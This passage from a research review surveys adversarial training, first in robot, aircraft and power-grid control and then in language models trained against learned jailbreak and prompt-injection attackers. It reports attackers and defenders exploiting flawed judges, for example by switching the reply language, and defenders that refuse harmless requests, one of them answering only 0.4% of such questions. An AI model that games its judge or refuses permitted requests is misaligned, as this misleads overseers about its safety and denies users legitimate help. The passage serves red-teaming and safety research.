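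The plateau may not be an equilibrium, though. With such generous limits, the attacker may have left the controller little to learn from.

### The worst cases, +7.9% and −39%

The team then picked the strongest controller and the strongest attacker from each schedule, added the controller trained on ordinary noise, and tested every pairing in five standard wind conditions. The latest-opponent controller, from round 7, produced at least 7.9% more power than no steering in every pairing. The controller trained on ordinary noise produced 39% less in its worst pairing, and the paper reports a worst case of 32% less among the others.

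In one recorded attack, the attacker made the rear turbine's power read zero and falsified other signals. The controller trained on ordinary noise responded with yaw offsets so extreme that they would probably have broken a real turbine. Against the same attacker, the round 7 controller produced 15.8% more power than no steering.

The +7.9% figure is the worst result against a few selected attackers, so it is not a guarantee. The latest-opponent schedule had trained an attacker against each controller, and those attackers usually won. The final comparison included only one attacker from that schedule, which may not have been the one trained against the round 7 controller. Nobody trained several fresh attackers against the finished controller, so its worst case could be much lower. The team chose the round 7 controller because it did best on average against the attackers from its schedule.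 A developer who deployed the last controller instead could have got one that could no longer operate normally.

The ranking of the three schedules is even less certain. Quick and colleagues warn that results vary greatly between random seeds and would almost certainly change with new ones. Simultaneous training also ran on a single copy of the simulated farm, updating the networks every 2,048 steps. The other schedules ran six copies for 512 steps each, so each update used 3,072 steps of more varied experience. This difference may partly explain why simultaneous training produced weak controllers.

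The attackers' ranking depends on the measure. The latest-opponent attacker was the strongest in the final comparison. The simultaneous attackers were by far the strongest when the team averaged each attacker's results over all the controllers from its own schedule, but an attacker also looks strong on this measure if those controllers are weak. The simultaneous attackers were also the strongest against an expert controller that the team did not train and that calculates yaw offsets with a physical model of the wakes.

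That expert controller applies its offsets relative to the true wind direction, so false readings can at worst remove the benefit of steering. Four of the latest-opponent attackers brought that benefit close to zero, but none could make the controller do much worse. A similar limit on the learned controllers may be a simpler defence than adversarial training and might have prevented the 39% loss on its own, provided that the attacker could not falsify the direction that the limit relies on.

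The simulation had no turbulence, and the wind direction varied by only 6°. In a larger farm, each false reading could affect many more turbines. The team says that comparing this many training runs on a larger farm would take too much computation.

### A small aircraft with an uncertain model

In aircraft control, the attacker can represent errors in the engineers' model of the aircraft. Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, used RARL to train a controller to fly a simulated 4.9-kilogram aircraft along figure-of-eight paths. The attacker changes the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and torques on the aircraft. The team used flight data to limit the size and speed of these changes. The aircraft also faces random wind, gusts and sensor noise.

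The controller and the attacker took turns, each updating once per iteration. The attacker learned to keep the coefficients at their limits most of the time. In one example, it made them oscillate as the aircraft came out of a turn, when the controller may have been most vulnerable.

The table compares this training with random changes to the coefficients under the same limits. Each row averages four controllers with 1,000 test flights each:

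| Training | Iterations | Mean distance from path | Largest distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 100 | 4.76 m | 8.50 m |
| Random changes | 500 | 4.94 m | 8.81 m |
| Learned attacker | 100 | 5.83 m | 10.85 m |
| Learned attacker | 500 | 4.21 m | 6.46 m |

Training against an attacker produced the worst controllers after 100 iterations and the best after 500, so stopping at 100 would have led to the opposite conclusion. The gain was clearest in the largest errors, where all four of the best controllers did better than all eight trained on random changes. Extra simulated experience for the attacker is unlikely to explain the gain, since training on random changes for five times as long did not reduce the errors.

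The attacker in these tests had trained against a different controller, which engineers had designed from a model of the aircraft. The results therefore show how the learned controllers cope with an unfamiliar attacker, but not how they cope with one trained to find their weaknesses.

Marquis and colleagues also trained one controller for 1,000 iterations and compared it with the model-based controller. The learned controller's mean distance from the path was 2.29 metres under random changes and 2.77 metres under attack, compared with 4.98 and 5.96 metres for the model-based controller. The learned controller was much more accurate, but the attack increased its error by 21% and the model-based controller's by 20%, so the comparison is better evidence of accuracy than of robustness.

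### Four-legged robots that fall on flat ground

In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One of the controllers rarely failed in the real world and had guided the robot through caves and tunnels for the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition.

The attacker could combine three kinds of interference, with limits that the team based on experience in the field:

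- commands to walk at up to 0.5 metres per second or turn at up to 0.5 radians per second
- errors of up to 3° in the robot's estimate of its orientation
- forces of up to 15 newtons on each foot along each axis

Each could change by at most a tenth of its limit every 0.02 seconds. The 3° limit is realistic because the robot's estimates were off by almost 3° as it crossed a flat indoor floor. The team also penalised attacks that jumped between extremes, since real sensor errors change more smoothly.

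No single kind of interference made the robot fall within these limits, but every combination of two or three did. In simulation, the attacker also used the terrain by turning the robot towards the edge of some stairs and then making it fall there.

Whether the attack worked depended on the attacker's reward. An attacker given the negative of the controller's reward, as in a zero-sum game, never made the robot fall. The controller's reward depends largely on details such as how closely the robot follows the commanded speed, so this attacker learned to make the robot walk badly. The successful attackers lost reward for every moment the robot stayed up, and gained reward for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its joints. A controller trained to an equilibrium of this zero-sum game could therefore have a good worst-case reward and still fall over, if its reward does not penalise falls heavily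 enough.

Common tests would have missed these weaknesses. On a simpler controller that walks without seeing the terrain, the team tried four standard push tests with forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials, but the learned attacker made the robot fall every time. The team also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot with joysticks. Only three succeeded, and their attacks took between 4.0 and 11.5 seconds on average. A learned attacker with similar information and reaction speed took 1.4 seconds.

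### Repairing the robot and attacking it again

To repair the competition controller, Shi and colleagues trained it further, using the learned attacker 5% of the time and ordinary random disturbances the rest of the time. They kept the attacker's share low because constant attacks can make a robot too cautious. The repaired controller followed speed commands about as accurately as before, and its average error changed by at most 0.008 metres per second.

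They then trained new attackers against it. These failed in simulation, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and on the real robot while an operator pushed it. This is among the most encouraging results for repair in these experiments, particularly because the controller kept its normal performance. But the paper does not report how many random seeds the new attackers used, and it notes that each training run tends to find only one kind of attack. The attackers also never altered the 208 height measurements that the controller uses to sense the ground, which the team expects to be vulnerable too.

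Two experiments with the simpler controller show that a repair can leave other weaknesses. In one, the first attacker could push the robot to only one side. After the repair, a new attacker that could push to either side pushed mainly to the side the first could not. In the other, the team trained a controller with almost no sideways pushes. The first attacker made it fall by pushing it to the left, and after a repair, a second attacker made it fall by pushing it to the right. A second repair made it more resistant to pushes to either side. Two rounds may have been enough here because there were only two sides to cover, whereas nine rounds were not enough in Go. The team checked the second repair with constant pushes but did not report training a third attacker.

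### A humanoid on stairs and gravel

In *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of training helps a real robot when nobody is attacking it. They trained separate controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, for walking over rough terrain and for copying recorded human movements.

The attacker could alter the robot's sensor readings, its map of the ground, its joint commands and the strength of its motors. It also chose when to attack and was penalized for each step on which it attacked. The controller and attacker trained in turns, starting from a controller that could already walk. The attacker received extra reward for tilting the robot or making it fall, so the game was not zero-sum, as in the four-legged study.

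The penalty matters because a controller under constant attack learns to move cautiously all the time. In simulation, controllers trained against a constant attacker did worse in undisturbed conditions than ones trained with random disturbances. With the penalty, the attacker learned to wait for a vulnerable moment, leaving the robot alone on flat ground and attacking when the robot began to climb stairs. A moderate penalty worked best, since a very high one made attacks too rare to teach the controller much.

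The team then tested two walking controllers on the real robot, with 20 attempts on each terrain:

| Terrain | Trained with random disturbances | Trained with the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Across all five terrains, the first controller succeeded in 64 of 100 attempts and the second in 90. Twenty attempts per terrain are too few to establish the smaller differences, such as the one on grass, but the overall difference is unlikely to be chance. In a separate test, the robot had to copy a 48-second dance. It lost its balance after 26 seconds when using the controller trained with random disturbances, but finished the dance when using the one trained with the attacker.

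These results support the original argument for RARL, that an attacker can stand in for differences between simulation and reality. They do not measure how exploitable the controller is, because Zhang and colleagues do not report training a new attacker against the finished controller, and they tested the real robot only on natural terrain and movements.

### Power grids

When a line fails in a power grid, its current moves to other lines. If these overload and fail too, they can cause a blackout. In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, programs try to prevent this by changing how lines connect at substations and how much each generator produces.

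In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained an attacker to disconnect power lines on a simulated grid with 59 lines. It could attack at most once every 50 steps and could choose from only about a sixth of the lines, excluding any whose loss would cause an immediate blackout. The winner of one 2020 competition survived an average of 738 of 864 steps without the attacker and 35 with it. Most attacks needed to cut only one line to cause a blackout.

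The team then retrained the controller against this frozen attacker. They chose not to alternate, because earlier work suggested that alternation converges slowly without adding robustness. The table shows the average number of steps before a blackout. For the columns with an attacker, the team tested each controller three times and kept the lowest score:

| Attacks during retraining | No attack | Random line cuts | Cuts favouring busy lines | Learned attacker |
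|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random line cuts | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Cuts favouring busy lines | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Learned attacker | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Retraining the controller against the learned attacker helped in every test, including normal operation, where it had no blackouts. Retraining against random cuts gave no protection against the learned attacker. But even the controller retrained against the learned attacker still failed well before the end under attack, and Pan and colleagues did not train a new attacker against it.

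The attacks also worked on other controllers. An attacker trained against the competition winner cut the third-placed program's survival from 451 steps to 98. The team concludes that the attacker had learned which lines are critical, not just the quirks of one program. Part of the weakness may therefore lie in the grid itself, and nobody knows how long the best possible controller would survive these attacks.

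Limits on the attacker can also reward the wrong defence. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a newer grid benchmark that cancels an attack in a region if an attackable line there is already disconnected, so a controller can prevent attacks by keeping such a line out of service. An attacker free to choose another line could take advantage of the missing one, so a high score under this rule might not carry over to a real grid. The study does not describe this attacker as learned, but a controller training against a learned attacker could adapt to its limits in the same way.

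### False measurements and false demand

An attacker can also falsify what the controller sees without changing the grid itself. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) compared three such attackers on a small simulated grid. One made random errors, one used estimated gradients to choose small changes likely to be harmful, and one learned when and how to attack. The controller kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time against the gradient attacker and most levels of random error, but less than 30% of both against the learned attacker.

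The learned attacker changed about 53 of the controller's decisions per 1,000 steps, compared with fewer than two for the gradient attacker. But the learned attacker could replace readings with zero or a very large number, while the gradient attacker had to stay within 10% of the true value, so the comparison does not show how much of the damage came from learning. Tjhay and colleagues did not repair the controller.

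In *Learning-Enabled Adaptive Voltage Protection Against Load Alteration Attacks On Smart Grids*, B., Maiti and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker and a defender together. The attacker falsifies temperature readings in air conditioners so that they draw more power at the point where the grid is least stable. The defender adjusts the voltage thresholds at which protective equipment switches on. After 500 training episodes, they ran both learned policies with a simulated grid on a real-time hardware simulator, which shows whether the defence can react quickly enough.

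The voltage at the attacked point dropped to zero with fixed thresholds but stayed at about 100 kilovolts with the learned defence. That is half the normal level and below the paper's lower limit for safe operation, 176 kilovolts, though the team counts it as averting a blackout. The defence also reacted too early at two of the seven noise levels tested.

B. and colleagues argue that the defence can withstand any attack of this kind, because the game has an equilibrium and the training finds it. An equilibrium may well exist, but they tested the defender only against the attacker it had trained with, so their tests do not show that the two neural networks reached it in 500 episodes of training.

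### Jamming a drone's controls

Attackers can also block a controller's commands. Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, trained a jammer against frozen controllers for a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. While the jammer is active, the motors keep following the last command they received. The jammer is rewarded for destabilising the machine and penalised for time spent jamming.

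The learned jammer crashed all four controllers on each machine in every episode. Simpler jammers were less reliable. One that jammed whenever doing so would immediately make the machine less stable failed to crash the drone's conventional linear controller in 42% of episodes. The learned jammer crashed the same controller after an average of 0.76 seconds of jamming, or about 19 steps of 0.04 seconds.

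Haroon and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much jamming a crash needs. They use an energy-like quantity V that grows as the machine moves away from balance. If V starts at V₀, a crash requires at least V_crit, and one jammed step can multiply V by at most G², then the number of jammed steps must be at least

ln(V_crit/V₀) / (2 ln G)

For the drone, V has to grow about 9.1 times before a crash, and G is 1.26. Four jammed steps can multiply V by at most 6.4 and five by at most 10.1, so no jammer can cause a crash in fewer than five. The proof uses a simplified linear model of the drone near its balance point, and V₀ is an average starting value. Within that model, the proof covers every possible jamming schedule, including ones that no attacker has learned. Together, the proof and the attack suggest that the minimum number of jammed steps needed to cause a crash is between about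 5 and 19. Most of the other studies show only how well their own attackers did. The team did not try to train more robust controllers.

### Chasing drones and aerial combat

In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) trained a team of simulated drones to catch another drone in nets. The two sides took turns learning. Each played half its games against the latest opponent and half against earlier ones, with the hardest opponents appearing most often. Training took 10 billion steps, or about five and a half hours on a single graphics card. The trained pursuers did better than simpler pursuit rules, and training against past opponents made the policies more robust.

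The escaping drone quickly learned to exploit the pursuers by flying close to the walls, which they avoided because they lost reward for leaving the arena. Gavin and Bronz responded by penalising the drone for entering a zone along each wall, which confined it to a central space of 12 × 12 × 6 metres in an arena of 32 × 32 × 16 metres, or about 5% of the volume. The penalty encouraged agile flight in the open, as intended, but it also removed the attack from the game. The pursuers therefore did not learn to handle an intruder near the walls, and a real one would have no reason to stay in the centre.

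*Reinforcement Learning Based Self-play and State Stacking Techniques* (2023) studied aerial combat with noisy sensors, and regularly replaced the opponent with a copy of the learning agent. It reports that in 1,000 test matches per setting against an opponent trained without self-play, three of the four self-play agents won between 726 and 758 matches and the other won 574. Nobody trained an attacker against the self-play agents.

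### How far the evidence reaches beyond simulation

Only three of these studies report results from hardware:

| System | What ran on hardware | Attacker during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | The real robot, before and after repair | Learned attackers, including new ones after the repair |
| Humanoid robot | The real robot, on five terrains and in a dance | None |
| Voltage protection | A real-time simulator of the grid | The attacker from training |

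The four-legged robot provides the strongest evidence. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the attack toppled the robot in simulation, and the team had to stop the real robot just before it fell. With errors of up to 2°, the robot stayed up both in simulation and in the real test. The simulation therefore predicted both the controller's weakness and roughly how large an error would trigger it. The team could apply the learned forces on the feet only in simulation, so the real test did not cover that part of the attack.

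A failed attack on a real machine is harder to interpret. These attackers learned in simulation, where they could make a robot fall thousands of times without damaging it. The real robot behaves slightly differently from the simulated one, so an attacker that is close to a best response in simulation may be much weaker against it. The repaired four-legged robot's resistance to new attacks is therefore less certain than the original robot's failure.

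The wind-farm and aircraft controllers have not had even that test, and both teams list it as future work. The aircraft study is more realistic in one respect, because its attacker's limits come from flight data. The wind-farm attacker can report wind speeds wrong by more than half, so both the 39% loss and the 7.9% gain may change considerably with real sensor errors.

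## Language models trained against an attacker

An attacker for a language model needs no simulator, because it attacks by writing text that the real model can read. But it needs a way to score its attacks. No rule determines whether an answer is harmful the way the rules of Go determine who won, so researchers have another language model, the judge, score each exchange.

A round usually starts with a seed, a plainly worded request. The attacker rewrites the seed to get past the defender's safety training, the defender answers, and the judge labels the answer harmful or safe. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker to draw out harmful answers and the defender to avoid them. The seeds include some harmless requests, because a defender trained only on harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

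### When the judge is wrong

The judge's labels replace the exact payoff of a board game, so both players learn to score well on those labels, whether or not they are correct. If the judge misses a kind of harmful answer, training doesn't penalize the defender for giving it or reward the attacker for eliciting it. If the judge labels safe answers harmful, the attacker can win without finding a real weakness.

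*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that exploited an automatic check for banned symbols. The check also rejected Chinese characters, so the attacker won by asking for a reply in Chinese. Defenders can exploit such errors too. The defender in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gets no reward if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are non-Latin, because it might otherwise evade the judge by switching languages.

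### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, train a single model to attack and defend at the same time. In their method, Self-RedTeam, each role first writes private reasoning that the other cannot see. A judge called WildGuard then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether it was a refusal. The defender's reward combines an amount h for avoiding harm with an amount f for refusing only when it should:

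| Judge's label for the request | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | h + f | h − f | −h − f |
| Harmless | h − f | h + f | f − h |

The attacker receives the negative of these amounts, plus a bonus if the judge puts the rewritten request in the same category as the seed. Both roles also receive a bonus for following the required format.

An error by the judge can change what the defender should do. Suppose the attacker disguises a harmful request so well that the judge labels it harmless. A refusal then earns h − f and a harmful answer earns f − h, so refusing earns more only if h is larger than f. The category bonus also discourages the attacker from writing such requests, although they may be the most dangerous.

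Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They compared Self-RedTeam with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. In both cases they also trained the model on ordinary conversations, because self-play alone cut the largest model's score for conversational quality from 36.9 to 21.0. These are the results for that model, Qwen2.5-14B:

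| Benchmark | Before training | Fixed attacks | Self-RedTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, attacks that succeed | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest, attacks that succeed | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| HarmBench, attacks that succeed | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN, attacks that succeed | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

An attacker that adapts therefore helped on three of the four sets of attacks. Liu and colleagues did not test a version that attacks and repairs in turns, although they present their method as an improvement on that usual practice. The closest test comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues, who trained separate models in turns and compared switching every 10 steps with switching after every step. Longer turns gave slightly safer defenders on average (4.9% of HarmBench attacks succeeded, compared with 6.0%), but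 the difference is within the variation between their three training runs.

### The theorem and its premises

Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about an idealised version of the game. An unsafe answer scores −1, a safe one scores 0 or more, and a refusal always counts as safe. If the attacker's and defender's policies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt scores 0 or more, which means the judge rates it safe.

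To prove this, suppose the defender in an equilibrium pair gave an unsafe answer to some prompt. An attacker that always sent that prompt would limit the defender's score to −1, so the equilibrium attacker must limit it to −1 or lower. But the defender could then raise its score to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, in which case the guarantee holds only on average. Suppose the game's value is 0 and the defender would answer a prompt the attacker never sends perfectly 60% of the time, scoring 1, and unsafely 40% of the time, scoring -1. Its average score on that prompt would be 0.2. The attacker would gain nothing by sending this prompt, so the pair can be an equilibrium even though the defender would often answer it unsafely.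 *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring the defender's policy to be optimal for each prompt separately. But a defender gets no direct practice on prompts its attacker never sends, so training may not produce such a policy.

Liu and colleagues point out that the theorem also does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium. They stopped training after 200 steps, when the defender was almost always safe against its own attacker. They then tested the defender with PAIR, a method in which a language model repeatedly refines its request using the defender's replies. PAIR still got harmful answers from the 14-billion-parameter model for 10.8% of requests, down from 21.8% before training.

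The claim about "every possible prompt" also assumes an attacker that could send any prompt. But the trained attacker only rewrites the seeds it receives, and training penalizes it for departing from the original model's way of writing. So even if training converged, it might reach only an equilibrium of a narrower game.

Real attackers can also spread a harmful task over several messages that each look innocent. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a defender which sees only a fixed number of recent messages cannot, in general, both prevent every such attack and remain useful. The same message may be harmless in one conversation and complete a harmful task in another, and the earlier messages that distinguish the two may lie further back than the defender can see. A running record of the relevant history can solve this, but in the worst case an exact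 record needs exponentially many states.

Finally, the theorem covers only what the judge considers safe. Liu and colleagues trained one model with a different judge, and it still improved when WildGuard scored it, so the gains do not depend entirely on using the same judge for training and testing. But some gains may not hold up under other judges. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Liu and colleagues report that the attack success rate on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks, fell from 39.0% to 22.2%. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, tested the released model with another judge and measured 36.3% both before and after training. Wen and colleagues, using a third judge, measured 32.7% before and 32.3% after. The released model may differ from the runs that Liu and colleagues averaged. All three teams found a large improvement on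 WildJailbreak.

### Separate models and a game that is not zero-sum

Paulus and colleagues train two separate models, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks on request cannot be a safe defender. Their method, AdvGame, avoids a zero-sum game because the attacker could win one by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame rewards the attacker for getting the defender to help with a harmful request or avoid answering a harmless one. Because the game is not zero-sum, even an equilibrium would not guarantee protection against other attackers.

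The judge in AdvGame compares two answers and picks the better one, because language models are more reliable at comparing answers than at giving each a score. Both players also generate their training examples with a running average of their recent weights. Paulus and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Test | Before training | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, attacks that succeed | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
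| WildJailbreak, attacks that succeed | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| DAN, attacks that succeed | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
| PAIR, attacks that succeed | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| GCG, attacks that succeed | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 71.8 | 71.9 | 71.8 |
| Conversation (ArenaHard) | 55.5 | 52.2 | 61.3 |

AdvGame was much safer than Self-RedTeam in every test except GCG, an attack that uses the defender's internals to search for strings of text that are often unreadable. This exception is consistent with AdvGame's training, in which Paulus and colleagues deliberately limited the attacker to natural language.

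Training the attacker mattered less than other parts of the method. When the attacker did not learn to find better attacks, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 16.6%. It rose to 30.8% when the judge scored each answer separately, and to 49.5% without the averaged weights. With separate scores, the rewards looked better during training but the final defender was less safe, which suggests that the players had learned to exploit the judge.

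### Attackers from outside the training run

Nobody knew the value of the game in most of the robot experiments, but here it is zero if only safety counts, because a defender that always refuses never gives a harmful answer. Any attacker's success rate is therefore a lower bound on the defender's exploitability, if the judge is right. By this measure, the GCG result implies that the exploitability of AdvGame's defender is at least 25 percentage points.

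Wen and colleagues trained separate models in turns, starting from an attacker that had already learned 20 styles of rewriting. When they played attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other, the results levelled off, which they interpreted as an equilibrium. But these matches included only attacks that training had found, and other methods still worked on the finished 7-billion-parameter defender. PAIR succeeded on 25% of requests, the stronger AutoDAN-Turbo on 55%, and an attack that unfolds over several messages on 85%, down from 95% before training.

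OpenAI has used self-play on a much larger scale. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once, using about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. GPT-Red specialises in prompt injections, which are instructions planted in the text a model reads, such as a web page or an email. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, released in 2026. In a test modelled on a public competition, GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6, even though it could query the model repeatedly and refine its attacks. On strong attacks and kinds of task that the team had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts, depending on the test.

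GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. An attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6 might do considerably better. In Go, attackers trained against the repaired programs kept beating them.

### Attackers that repeat one trick

An attacker earns the same reward for repeating a successful trick as for finding a new one. If it settles on a few tricks, the defender learns to block those, the attacker's success rate falls, and the defender looks safer than it is.

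Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how varied the attacks remained in three training runs. Tava used a separate model to represent each attack's meaning as a list of numbers, then calculated the average distance between attacks written for the same request. After 12 rounds, this distance had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its original value. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt beat the original, untrained defender rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. The attacks also got longer, and longer attacks tend to be closer together on this measure. Among attacks of similar length, the distance fell to between 68% and 72% of its original value.

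After four rounds, variety was still at 108%, 84% and 79% in the three runs, so a short experiment could have missed the later loss of variety. Tava did not run a comparison with a frozen defender, so these results do not show whether training the two sides together caused the loss.

Other experiments suggest that attacks stay more varied when the defender keeps learning. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a frozen defender used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. In *TriPlay-RL* (2026), attack variety scored 0.588 when both sides were trained repeatedly and similar attacks were penalized. The score was 0.514 without the penalty and 0.156 without the repeated training. However, Wallace and colleagues found that attackers often settled on a narrow set of strategies even when their single defender was also learning. Training against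 many different defenders worked better because the attacker had to find each one's particular weakness.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of making the attacker's wording more random, but neither solved the problem. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other kept the wording random but didn't change the main strategy. They suspect that narrow attacks explain why their defender did worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training against their stronger attacker cut the attack success rate on WildGuardTest from 23.7% to 1.7%, but on DAN only from 39.3% to 24.0%. They suggest rewarding the attacker for new strategies instead of new wording.

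### Defenders that refuse harmless requests

A defender can also score well by refusing too much. La Malfa and colleagues prove that if only safety counts, refusing every request is an optimal policy, so reaching an equilibrium of that game does not show that a model is useful. They propose choosing, among defenders that never fail, the one that is most helpful in the worst case. The methods described here more simply include harmless requests in training and penalise the defender for refusing them. In GPT-Red's training, the defender also had to complete its original task.

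Without such a balance, a model can end up refusing harmless questions too. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier defence, latent adversarial training, on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. It stopped nearly all harmful answers, but the share of harmless questions the model answered in a test called XSTest fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Milder cases of over-refusal are easier to miss. Wen and colleagues trained one defender without an attacker, using plainly worded requests. On WildJailbreak it looked safer than their full method, with 12.7% of attacks succeeding compared with 19.8%, and it answered 99.6% of the harmless questions in XSTest. But it answered only 49.6% of harmless requests worded like attacks, compared with 96.8% for the full method. Paulus and colleagues report a similar problem with AdvGame on Llama, where the share of harmless XSTest questions answered rose from 84.4% to 88.0%,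 but the share of harmless requests answered when worded like attacks fell from 98.8% to 69.9%. Testers therefore need harmless requests written in the same style as the attacks, since a defender may have learned to refuse requests because of their style rather than because they are harmful.
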